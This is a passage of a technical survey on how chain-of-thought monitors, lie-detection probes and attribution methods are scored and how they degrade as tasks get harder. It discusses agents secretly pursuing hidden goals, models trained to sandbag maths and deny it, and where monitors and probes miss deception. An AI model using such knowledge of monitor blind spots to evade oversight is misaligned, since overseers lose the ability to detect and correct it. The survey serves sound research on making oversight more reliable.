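For those, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) uses g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one with both rates at 0.99 scores 0.98. A monitor that always says yes or always says no scores 0. A score below 0.25 can still be better than guessing. For example, a monitor that catches 20% of real cases and flags 5% of clean ones scores 0.19, but a random monitor that flagged 5% of clean cases would catch only 5% of the real ones.

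Ignoring the base rate is right for a degradation curve but can mislead someone deciding whether to use the monitor. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, about 91% of the alarms from a monitor with a g-mean² of 0.98 will be false.

### Scoring hint experiments

Many tests of CoT monitors add a hint to the prompt, such as a claim that a professor favours option B. The monitor has to determine whether the hint influenced the model's answer. But nobody knows which answers the hint influenced, because the model sometimes chooses B without it.

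OpenAI's score gets round this by running the model many times with and without the hint. If p₀ is the share of B answers without the hint and p₁ the share with it, then the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction. The monitor then gets a minimum-criterion TPR:

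TPR_mc = min(1, share of B answers flagged / R)

To get g-mean², researchers multiply this by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that if the true negative rate covered only runs without the hint, a monitor could score well just by avoiding false alarms on those runs.

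Suppose the model chooses B in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. Then R is 0.60/0.85, or 71%, and a monitor that flags 71% of the B answers gets a perfect TPR. But the hint may have influenced more than 71% of the B answers. The model might follow the hint in 80% of runs and ignore it in the other 20%, where it would still choose B a quarter of the time. It would then choose B in 80% + 5% = 85% of runs, the same rate as above. The hint would have influenced 80 of every 85 B answers, or 94%, so a monitor with a perfect TPR could be missing a quarter of the influenced answers.

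That quarter equals p₀, and the same is true for a hint of any strength. If the model follows the hint in a share f of runs, then p₁ = f + (1 − f)p₀, and a little algebra gives R = f(1 − p₀)/p₁. The share of B answers that the hint influenced is f/p₁. For a monitor that catches a share d of the influenced answers and flags no other B answers,

TPR_mc = min(1, d / (1 − p₀))

The strength of the hint has dropped out, but the baseline p₀ remains. This is a problem in a degradation study because the baseline usually changes with difficulty. If the hint points to the right answer, the baseline falls on harder questions because the model finds that answer less often without the hint. If the hint points to a wrong answer, the baseline tends to rise on harder questions because the model guesses more. The table shows an example with five answer options.

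| Hint points to | Level | Baseline p₀ | Influenced answers caught | TPR_mc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Easy | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Right answer | Medium | 40% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Right answer | Hard | 20% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | Easy | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer | Medium | 10% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer | Hard | 20% | 64% | 0.80 |

The score drops by a quarter when the hints point to the right answer, even though the monitor is no worse. When they point to a wrong answer, the monitor gets steadily worse but the score stays flat.

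Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, study a narrower group: the B answers that the model would not have given without the hint. In the example, if the model's choice without the hint has nothing to do with whether it follows the hint, these are 60 of every 85, since a quarter of the 80 influenced answers would have been B anyway. They prove that TPR_mc is only an upper bound on the share of this group that the monitor catches, and that the lower bound is

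max(0, (share of B answers flagged + R − 1) / R)

The upper bound assumes that the monitor flags as many as possible of the answers the hint caused, and the lower bound assumes that it flags as few as possible. In the example, a monitor that flags 71% of the B answers catches between 58% and 100% of the ones the hint caused. More runs would not narrow this range, but a lower baseline would, and the two bounds meet when p₀ is zero.

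The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues tested training methods meant to make reasoning easier to monitor, in one test the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points out of 100 while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22. Both scores come from the same runs, so there's little reason to report only one. Fu and colleagues say that an OpenAI research note from October 2026 derives equivalent bounds.

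A weak hint makes the test far too easy. In the LessWrong post's example, a hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 31%. R is then 1/31, so a monitor needs to flag only one B answer in 31 for a perfect TPR. A monitor that flagged one run in 31 at random would meet that target, and its two true negative rates and its g-mean² would all be about 0.97, well above the usual 0.25 for guessing.

Researchers therefore exclude weak hints. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps only cases in which the hint or other intervention changes the output at least 5% of the time, and Bürger and colleagues require a rise of more than eight percentage points. Even with an eight-point rise from a baseline of 30%, a monitor that flagged 21% of runs at random would reach a g-mean² of 0.79. Using tasks with many possible answers helps more, because the model then rarely gives the hinted answer by chance.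 Partly for this reason, Bürger and colleagues chose difficult tasks of this kind, including the medical diagnoses discussed later.

Bürger and colleagues leave out the true negative rates because a hint towards B might make a model reconsider and choose C, so a run that ends in another answer doesn't prove that the hint had no influence. Without these rates, however, a monitor could score perfectly by flagging everything. Reporting each part separately is safer than relying on the combined score. *Value Leakage* (2026) does this for one of its tests and finds true negative rates at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in g-mean² come mostly from TPR_mc. A degradation study should report the baseline, R, the share of answers flagged and both true negative rates at every level.

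### Noise and error bars

If a hint has no effect, the share of B answers will still be slightly higher with it than without it on about half the questions, because the number of runs is limited. Keeping every question with a positive difference therefore lets in many questions on which the hint does nothing. Keeping only those with large differences is better, but luck will tend to have exaggerated the effect on the questions that pass.

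Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, solve this by splitting the runs. They run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use 60% of each set to check whether the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and calculate the score on the rest, so luck in the first part doesn't carry over to the second. This changed one of their own results, an apparent fall in monitorability late in a model's training. By then the model hardly responded to the intervention, so the score had mostly been measuring noise. With the new filter, too few questions passed to report results from that late stage.

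The filter makes the test much smaller. With 18 runs of each kind for the first decision, a hint has to raise the share of B answers from 25% to about 56% for the question to pass. In the LessWrong post's tests of three models, between 16% and 24% of questions passed on AIME, a maths contest, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Only 3–5% passed on MATH, a set of generally easier maths problems. This may be because a model that can already solve a problem has little use for a hint. If so, the easy levels of a graded set will lose the most questions. Different models also keep different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. When Fu and colleagues compare a model before and after training, they use only the questions that qualify for both versions.

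Error bars have to reflect both the choice of questions and the randomness of the runs. Suppose a monitor reads 20 runs of each of 50 questions, and always catches the hint on half the questions but never on the others. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correct figure is about 7 points, because the test contains only 50 questions. Running each question another 100 times would not reduce the error.

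A hierarchical bootstrap estimates how much a score could vary with the choice of questions and from run to run. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, draws runs within each question in the same way, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give a confidence interval. The researcher should redo any filtering in each repetition, because which questions pass also depends partly on chance.

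### Ceilings and held-out levels

If a tool's score starts close to the maximum, the tool can get much worse without the score changing noticeably. Suppose a probe's scores for positive and negative cases each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the centres of the two curves are 4.4 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.999. If complexity reduces the distance by a quarter, to 3.3, the AUROC is still 0.99. A plot would show a flat line and then a sudden drop at some higher level of complexity. The cap in TPR_mc has a similar effect, as seen in the table, where the score is 1.00 on both easy and medium questions.

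Making the test harder at every level, such as by using a weaker monitor or more similar positive and negative cases, lowers scores to a range where changes are visible. Reporting the distance between the two curves, or the ratio in TPR_mc before the cap, also helps. A tool that already scores at chance on level 3 can't get any worse on level 4, so higher levels can't be used to measure how fast it degrades.

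Researchers should leave some levels out when building the tool. For the box puzzle, a researcher might train a probe on puzzles with one, two, three and five steps, and use only those levels to choose the layer and the alarm threshold. Puzzles with four steps then test whether the probe works between the levels used in training, and puzzles with six to eight steps test whether it works beyond them. Training another probe on separate puzzles at each of the higher levels helps to explain a low score, as it did with the five-city statements. If the researcher looked at results on the held-out levels and then picked a better layer, those levels would no longer be a fair test, and the researcher would need new ones.

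## Measuring probes

To train a linear probe for the box puzzle, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand puzzles and saves the activations from one layer at the last token of each prompt. Each puzzle gets the label 1 if its final box is red and 0 if it is blue. Training then looks for the weights w that bring the probe's output, p = σ(w · (h − μ)), as close as possible to the labels. As before, h is the list of activations and μ is its average over the training set. The usual measure of how far the probe is from the labels is the cross-entropy loss,

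L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the label of puzzle i and N is the number of puzzles. Confident wrong answers cost the most. The slope of this loss is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)(hᵢ − μ), so each training step adds to w some of the activations of red puzzles that scored too low, and subtracts some of the activations of blue puzzles that scored too high. The language model itself doesn't change.

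Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer. They trained each one for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the other 30%. For the five-city task, each probe had 4,096 weights and 1,400 training statements. With more weights than examples, a probe can nearly always fit its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on new statements is informative.

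### Same-level and easy-to-hard tests

A probe tested on five-step puzzles can be trained on other five-step puzzles (a same-level test) or on puzzles with one or two steps (an easy-to-hard test).

Real use is much closer to the easy-to-hard test. It is much easier to label statements about which country a city is in than to collect 1,000 labelled examples of an AI agent hiding a flaw in a large program. If people could label the hard cases easily and reliably, they would have less need for a probe.

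In an experiment, however, the researcher knows the answers at every level and can run both tests. The difference between the two results shows how much performance is lost by training on the easy task. On five-city statements, the two-city probe has an AUROC of 0.57, about 0.43 below its score on two-city statements. A probe trained on five-city statements still falls about 0.18 short of that score, so training on the easy task accounts for the other 0.25. This split is approximate because the five-city probe might do better with more training data.

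AUROC can also miss a failure. Suppose every activation on the harder puzzles shifts by the same amount. All the probe's scores then move up or down together, which leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged. But an alarm threshold chosen on easy puzzles might flag every hard puzzle, or none. An easy-to-hard test should therefore also report the true positive and true negative rates at that threshold.

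### Counting cities and checking sums

Poulis and colleagues used six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones. The first three factual tasks require only retrieving facts, and the other three involve counting.

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
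| Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany |
| Two counts among six cities | Of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin and Boston, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

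Half the statements in each task are true. The false sums are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate is rarely enough to spot them. The four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, have 2 to 9 billion parameters. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counting caused difficulty in all four models.

Probes trained on single facts did well on negated facts and pairs of facts but badly on counts among five or six cities. Training on the two-city count didn't solve the problem (the score was 0.57), likely because a model can check that two cities are both in France without counting. It can look up each city and combine the results, as it would for a statement joining two facts. Two findings support this explanation. The truth of two-city statements becomes readable in early layers, as it does for single facts, while the truth of five-city statements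 becomes readable in late layers, as it does for arithmetic. The break in same-level scores also comes at lists of three, the shortest for which checking two cities is not enough.

The two-city probe was therefore trained on a task without the operation that makes the five-city task hard. The result shows that training data can seem relevant when it isn't, but it is weaker evidence about whether a probe trained on easy counting can handle harder counting. Training on three-city lists and testing on five would test that better.

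In arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation scored well on its own task, much worse on two operations and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. No obvious shortcut explains this, but training on easier problems may have lowered the scores only slightly. When the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation problems scored only 0.59 on them. Models of this size may be unable to work out such a sum in a single forward pass, which would leave little for a probe to detect.

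The choice of layer matters even where same-level scores are almost perfect. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on single facts made almost no mistakes on them. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. They were probably detecting something like whether the city and country belong together, which is a sign of truth in "Paris is in France" and of falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The problem was gone by the middle layers. A same-level test would not distinguish these layers, so it's safer to choose the layer with a small easy-to-hard test, such as training probes on puzzles with one or two steps and comparing layers on puzzles with three.

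The prompt also affects probe directions and how well probes generalize. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". On the factual retrieval tasks, the two versions produced nearly perpendicular probe directions. Asking the question helped some probes generalize. Those trained on two operations were weak on the retrieval tasks without the question but averaged 0.96 with it. Starting the prompt with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" also changed the directions but didn't bring the same improvement. None of the prompts made probes trained on easier tasks do well on the harder counts. If a study's instructions change from one level to the next, researchers could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of complexity.

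Poulis and colleagues warn that their harder statements are also longer. Length doesn't indicate which statements are true within a task, but it can change the activations enough to make a probe trained on shorter statements less accurate. Naming six cities every time and asking about only the first two, three or five would keep the length nearly constant. Other surface differences should be controlled too, since Sahoo and colleagues traced perfect scores to question format.

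### When easy examples are enough

Two years earlier, Hase and colleagues had found that easy training data worked surprisingly well. They measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard ones, or on none, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that easy training achieved:

Supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The result was usually between 70% and 100%. For school science questions sorted by grade, it was 96%, give or take 10 percentage points. Other estimates were much less certain. For questions that combine several facts, the result was 72%, give or take 93 points, so easy training may have achieved nothing on these questions.

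The closest equivalent for the two-city probe, using guessing rather than no training as the baseline, is (0.57 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50), or about 22%. The results disagree partly because most of the headline figures from Hase and colleagues come from putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B, not from probes. For questions that combine facts and for maths word problems, the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas Poulis and colleagues' probes had to detect the answer after a single pass over the statement.

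Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes, usually on 160 questions. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, then in most cases spending a fixed budget on easy labels led to higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels also gave higher accuracy on science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These comparisons either hold cost equal or give the hard labels more errors, so they don't show that an easy label is as useful as a correct hard one.

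Their probe also had a simpler task. It picked the highest-scoring answer to each question, so anything the question added equally to all the scores cancelled out. Poulis and colleagues required a probe to rank many different statements, with true ones above false ones, and such effects do not cancel in that ranking.

The questions also differ in what they require of the model. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a form that doesn't depend on how hard a question is. That is plausible when high-school and college chemistry questions both require the model to recognise a correct answer, but much less so when the hard task requires counting and the easy one doesn't. The two findings are compatible if training on easy examples works where the model has computed the answer and marks it as correct in the same way at both levels. Even then,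 it can work less well when the gap in difficulty is too wide. For college science questions, recovery fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes trained on easy questions in a situation closer to oversight. The models answered truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions did only slightly worse on hard questions than probes trained without that restriction. They could also recover much of the truth on Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

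### Different stages, different curves

A task can have several stages, and a probe for one may fail long before a probe for another. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2, a small language model, on finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. One way is to find the k smallest numbers and then take the largest of them. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k and built a probe for each stage.

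These probes used attention patterns, which show how much the last token draws on each number in the list, instead of activations. They were not linear, and classified each new case by comparing it with the most similar known ones. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than on an untrained network, and 100 is perfect.

| k | Model's accuracy | Finding the k smallest | Picking the right one |
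|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 94 | 98 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 88 | 93 |
| 6 | 92.6% | 87 | 95 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 79 | 94 |

The score for the first stage fell by 15 points and the score for the second by only four. An average of the two would have hidden that most of the drop was in the first stage. The first stage became readable in the early layers and the second only around layer 10 of 12, so a probe fixed at an early layer would have missed the second stage. Each k had its own copy of GPT-2, so some of the variation between rows may come from training the copies separately.

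Hou and colleagues found a larger difference when Meta's first LLaMA model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. As irrelevant statements brought the total from four to 24, the probe's score for identifying the useful statements fell from 45 to 9, while its score for putting them in order fell from 93 to 80. The larger drop is partly due to the metric, because the scores are based on F1 and the useful statements become rarer. If two statements are useful and a probe classifies 90% of both useful and useless ones correctly, its average F1 across the two classes drops from 0.90 with four statements to 0.77 with 24. In the number task, the classes become more balanced as k rises, so rarity can't explain the fall there.

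A version of LLaMA trained on the task shows that a falling probe score doesn't always indicate failing reasoning. The probe score for identifying useful statements fell from 48 to 17, but the model's accuracy was 100%. Either the model still found the statements in a way the probe couldn't detect, or it reached the right answers another way. In the version not trained on the task, accuracy correlated strongly with the score for the second stage (0.71) and only weakly with the score for the first (0.27).

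Sometimes the intermediate steps disappear from the activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a three-layer model that reasons by feeding activations back into itself instead of writing text. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by a new number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With two or three steps, the researchers could read every intermediate result in the activations. With four or more, they could reliably read only the last one or two.

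The earlier inputs still mattered. When Liang and Pan changed one and then copied in activations from an unchanged run, the model recovered some of its accuracy. It had apparently compressed the early steps into something other than a list of results. This arithmetic allows that because multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. Dividing by a prime doesn't allow the same shortcut, because multiplying by anything that isn't a multiple of the prime preserves all the information. With primes, the model's accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became harder or impossible to read. The amount a probe can find can therefore differ greatly between two tasks with the same number of steps.

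### Nonlinear probes and kinds of deception

A more flexible probe might detect what a linear one can't. For example, a quadratic probe can multiply pairs of activations, so it can detect the parity of two features. But flexibility won't help if the training cases lead the probe to detect the wrong thing.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven types of probe on two models with 24 and 27 billion parameters. They trained most of the probes on 1,000 examples of lies and honest replies, then tested them on other kinds of deception. The quadratic probe's average AUROC was 0.42 on the smaller model and 0.54 on the larger one, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for a linear probe. All four averages are close to 0.5, the score for guessing, so they are weak evidence about which type would be better with suitable training data.

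The linear probe failed most strikingly when the smaller model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. It scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, which means it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on half of the same test set, using activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half. Those activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the lies, but training on ordinary lies had taught the linear probe the wrong direction. The best layer also changed with the type of lie. Moving from the early layer to the later one raised the linear probe's score from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own nature but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects.

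*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain overstates what someone could achieve in advance because the probes were chosen using the test results, but probes chosen beforehand for a known kind of deception often beat the baseline on synthetic data. If the harder levels of a task set also introduced new kinds of deception, a probe's performance could fall at those levels even if complexity had no effect.

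Making a probe more flexible has helped more when it lets the probe use more of the text, as with Boppana and colleagues' attention probes. A testbed released in 2026 compares linear and attention probes on tasks that are hard to solve by reading.

### Tasks on which reading the chain of thought fails

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks, mostly about the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B. Some involve predicting what a model will do next, some involve detecting whether something in the prompt influenced its answer, and others involve comparing a piece of reasoning with the model's usual reasoning on the same question. The researchers compared several kinds of probe, and a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies, with monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which read the text. On six of the nine tasks, a probe or the word-frequency classifier beat every monitor.

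Probes beat the monitors most clearly at predicting whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning. The researchers generated 50 continuations for each case. They labelled a case positive if at least 45 stopped after 20 to 60 more tokens, and negative if at least 45 went on for over 200. They also matched the two groups by length, because long reasoning is more likely to be near its end. Probes trained on other subjects and tested on maths puzzles had AUROCs above 0.90. The monitors did worse than random, mainly because they predicted that Qwen was about to stop in at least 93% of cases, when this was true of only half.

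This doesn't prove that activations contained something the text lacked. The word-frequency classifier also did far better than the monitors on this task, so the text contained useful clues that GPT-5.2 missed. The probes and the classifier had learned from many labelled examples, while the monitors had seen a handful at most. To find out what activations add, researchers should compare a probe with a text classifier trained on the same cases.

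Activations may have helped more with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The test used only correct hints because monitors had reached AUROCs above 0.96 on an earlier version with wrong hints, often just by checking whether Qwen's answer was right. On a new subject, an attention probe had a g-mean² of 0.67, while the monitor without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40.

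Monitors were better than probes on the whole at telling whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, perhaps because a language model can estimate how much reasoning the question needs. All the methods were close to chance at recognising reasoning that led to an answer Qwen rarely gave. In predicting whether reasoning would make Qwen more or less confident, the probes did best on the subject they had trained on, but their g-mean² fell almost to zero on another subject. The attention probe's AUROC there was still 0.6, so it could still rank cases to some extent even though its threshold had become useless.

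The later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools. Narrow classifiers, monitors and the agent each performed best on some tasks. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks with a human baseline. The tasks aren't graded by complexity, so they provide no degradation curve, but several could be adapted to provide one. For example, the task of predicting when Qwen will stop could use problems that need different numbers of steps.

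### Probes on larger models

The models in the city experiment were small, and larger ones may be easier to probe. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models, with Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 among the largest. Their training set had about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should know is false. Most of the conversations were fairly simple, and only 5.5% included written reasoning. The test was much more complex, with agents carrying out long tasks using software tools while some secretly pursued a second goal.

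After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They measured the probe's score once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then took the difference. Subtracting removed the effect of anything in the situation that changed both scores equally, much as comparing answer options did for Hase and colleagues' probe.

On the secret-goal tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Almost all the probes improved with model size. Changing the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model (2 billion parameters), but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion or more. The prompt sensitivity that Poulis and colleagues found may therefore be partly a feature of small models.

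On most of the larger models, linear probes scored within 0.05 of more elaborate ones. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, probes with a hidden layer scored 0.94, and probes that read many tokens and several layers together scored 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the share of harmful steps each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless steps. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3. But they set each threshold using the test cases, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. They also didn't deliberately vary task difficulty, so these high scores don't show whether the probes did worse on more complex tasks.

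How well a lie-detection probe works can depend heavily on what the model represents when it is questioned. Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. For a model with a hidden goal of underperforming in maths, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. They argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. When they tested this by adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

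## Measuring attribution

When a model solves the box puzzle in writing, an overseer may want to know which of the 16 boxes its answer depended on. Attribution gives each box a share of the credit, and the shares are faithful if they match what happens to the answer when someone removes the credited boxes.

Token attribution assigns credit to words or sentences in the prompt and in the model's earlier text. Attribution graphs trace how the model's internal features influence one another.

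### Credit for the prompt and earlier text

The simplest way to calculate credit is to blank out one sentence at a time and record how much less likely the original output becomes. This takes a separate run for every sentence. A cheaper method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank version of the input and moves towards the real one in small steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the output is to each part:

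creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the blank one, F is the score the model gives the output, and α runs from 0 to 1. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total effect of the input.

Because the total is fixed, each fact's share of the credit shrinks as a task combines more facts. Suppose an answer fails if any one of k facts is missing, so that F is the product x₁x₂…xₖ. Integrated gradients then gives each fact 1/k of the credit. With eight facts, each gets 12.5%, although removing any of them would make the answer fail. A fixed cut-off for "important" would therefore miss more necessary facts as complexity rises, so it's safer to look at how a method ranks the facts.

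Written reasoning also makes attribution harder, because parts of the prompt can affect the answer indirectly, through earlier sentences. Suppose a model solves a three-step box puzzle by writing "Box 1 leads to box 7. Box 7 leads to box 12. Box 12 leads to box 4." The first sentence depends entirely on the prompt's entry for box 1. Suppose each later sentence depends half on the sentence before it and half on the prompt's entry for the box it starts from. Direct credit for the last sentence is then split between the second sentence and the entry for box 12. The entries for boxes 1 and 7 get no credit, even though the model would have reached a different box without them.

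To give them their share, a researcher has to follow every path from the last sentence back to the prompt, multiply the credits along each path, and add up the results. The entry for box 12 gets 1/2. The entry for box 7 gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so does the entry for box 1, whose path is one link longer but whose last link carries all the credit. If A is a table of the direct credits between every pair of sentences, the sum over all paths is

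A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because a sentence can't influence an earlier one.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses this formula in a method called CAGE, whose graphs link pieces of text rather than internal features. CAGE can start from any method of calculating direct credit. It sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the credits for each generated sentence add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz argue that without this step, positive and negative credits would cancel out along the paths and the totals would become unstable. Removing negative credits means CAGE can't show that part of a prompt counted against the answer.

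Direct credit goes mostly to nearby tokens. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing about images, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, 22% of a generated token's direct credit went to the token immediately before it, and 58% to the previous 20. When the researchers summed credit over all the paths, only 5% went to the token immediately before, and 75% went to tokens more than 20 back.

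In one example, the model's reasoning relied on a police officer's cap in an image. Direct credit ranked that part of the image 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to second, because the evidence had passed through many weak links. The image's share of the answer's credit was 0.7% with direct links, 6.2% with paths of up to eight links and 8.5% with all paths, so a method that stopped after a few links would have missed most of that credit.

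Part of this shift occurs because early tokens have more tokens between them and the answer, and so more paths leading to it. A sum over paths therefore tends to give them more credit whether or not the model relied on them. Researchers need a separate test of whether the new credits are any better.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the parts of the prompt by their credit.
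2. Remove them one after another, starting with the highest, without putting any back.
3. After each removal, measure how likely the model is to produce its original output.
4. Plot this likelihood against the share of the prompt removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because it means the likelihood fell early. An insertion test instead starts from a blank prompt and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

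These tests require care in a degradation study because random rankings score better as tasks combine more facts. Suppose a prompt has 16 facts and the answer fails if any required fact is missing. The table shows the average number of facts a tester has to remove before the answer fails, or restore before the answer is correct again.

| Facts needed | Deletion, perfect ranking | Deletion, random ranking | Insertion, perfect ranking | Insertion, random ranking |
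|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.3 | 3 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.9 | 8 | 15.1 |

When the answer needs eight facts, a random ranking does almost as well on the deletion test as a perfect one. A method that had become useless at that level could appear to have improved. On the insertion test, the two rankings still score very differently, although the best possible score also changes. Researchers should run both tests and report the scores of a random and a perfect ranking at every level.

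A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from the facts that remain. In the box puzzle, each number from 1 to 16 appears in exactly one box, so a model could work out a missing entry from the other 15. The deletion test would then wrongly suggest that the entry didn't matter. Changing the number in the box is a better test, since the model would usually end up at a different box.

The model's written reasoning can hide an effect too. Yuan and colleagues keep the original response fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to all of it after each removal. If a tester removed the entry for box 1 from the three-step puzzle, the first sentence would become less likely, but the last might not, because the reasoning before it would still include the step from box 7 to box 12. A test that scored only the last sentence would therefore understate the importance of the early entries. Having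 the model write its reasoning again from the changed prompt avoids this, but it takes many more runs.

### How much summing paths helps

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct credit on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to list three of nine facts given in the prompt. Another, MorehopQA, includes questions such as how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. To answer, the model must first identify the film and its director.

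On these two tasks, the main comparison covered five ways of calculating direct credit, two models with 8 billion parameters, and two versions of the deletion score. One version uses only the ranking, and the other also checks that the size of each credit matches its effect. CAGE did better in all 40 tests, by an average of 11%. On maths word problems, where the tests covered all four models, it also did better in all 40, by an average of 16%.

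The 40 wins are not fully independent, because the tests reuse the same questions, models and direct credits. Some are also tiny, such as one where the area fell from 0.185 to 0.184 while the scores for individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.10. The larger gains are more convincing, such as the fall from 0.305 to 0.230 for Qwen on MorehopQA when the direct credits came from blanking out sentences.

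The maths problems also allow a check against known causes. Walker and Ewetz inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the real ones, then measured the share of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% across all 20. But its best score was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the real sentences fell outside that range. CAGE may have credited some of those sentences correctly, because an equal share isn't necessarily the right one.

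The two checks can give conflicting results. With integrated gradients on the larger Llama model, CAGE improved the deletion score from 0.429 to 0.412 (lower is better), but the share of real sentences with a reasonable amount of credit fell from 0.160 to 0.151. A better score on a deletion test shows that one ranking is better than another, but both rankings can still be poor.

Yuan and colleagues found a larger benefit on images. When they removed the sum over paths from their method and ranked image and text together, the deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.273 and the insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

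Neither study varied complexity on purpose. Difficulty differed only between datasets, which also differed in subject, length and format. CAGE gives the same result as direct credit when the model writes a single sentence, so its advantage should grow with the number of steps. Measuring how quickly it grows would require a graded set of tasks.

### Loss along a chain

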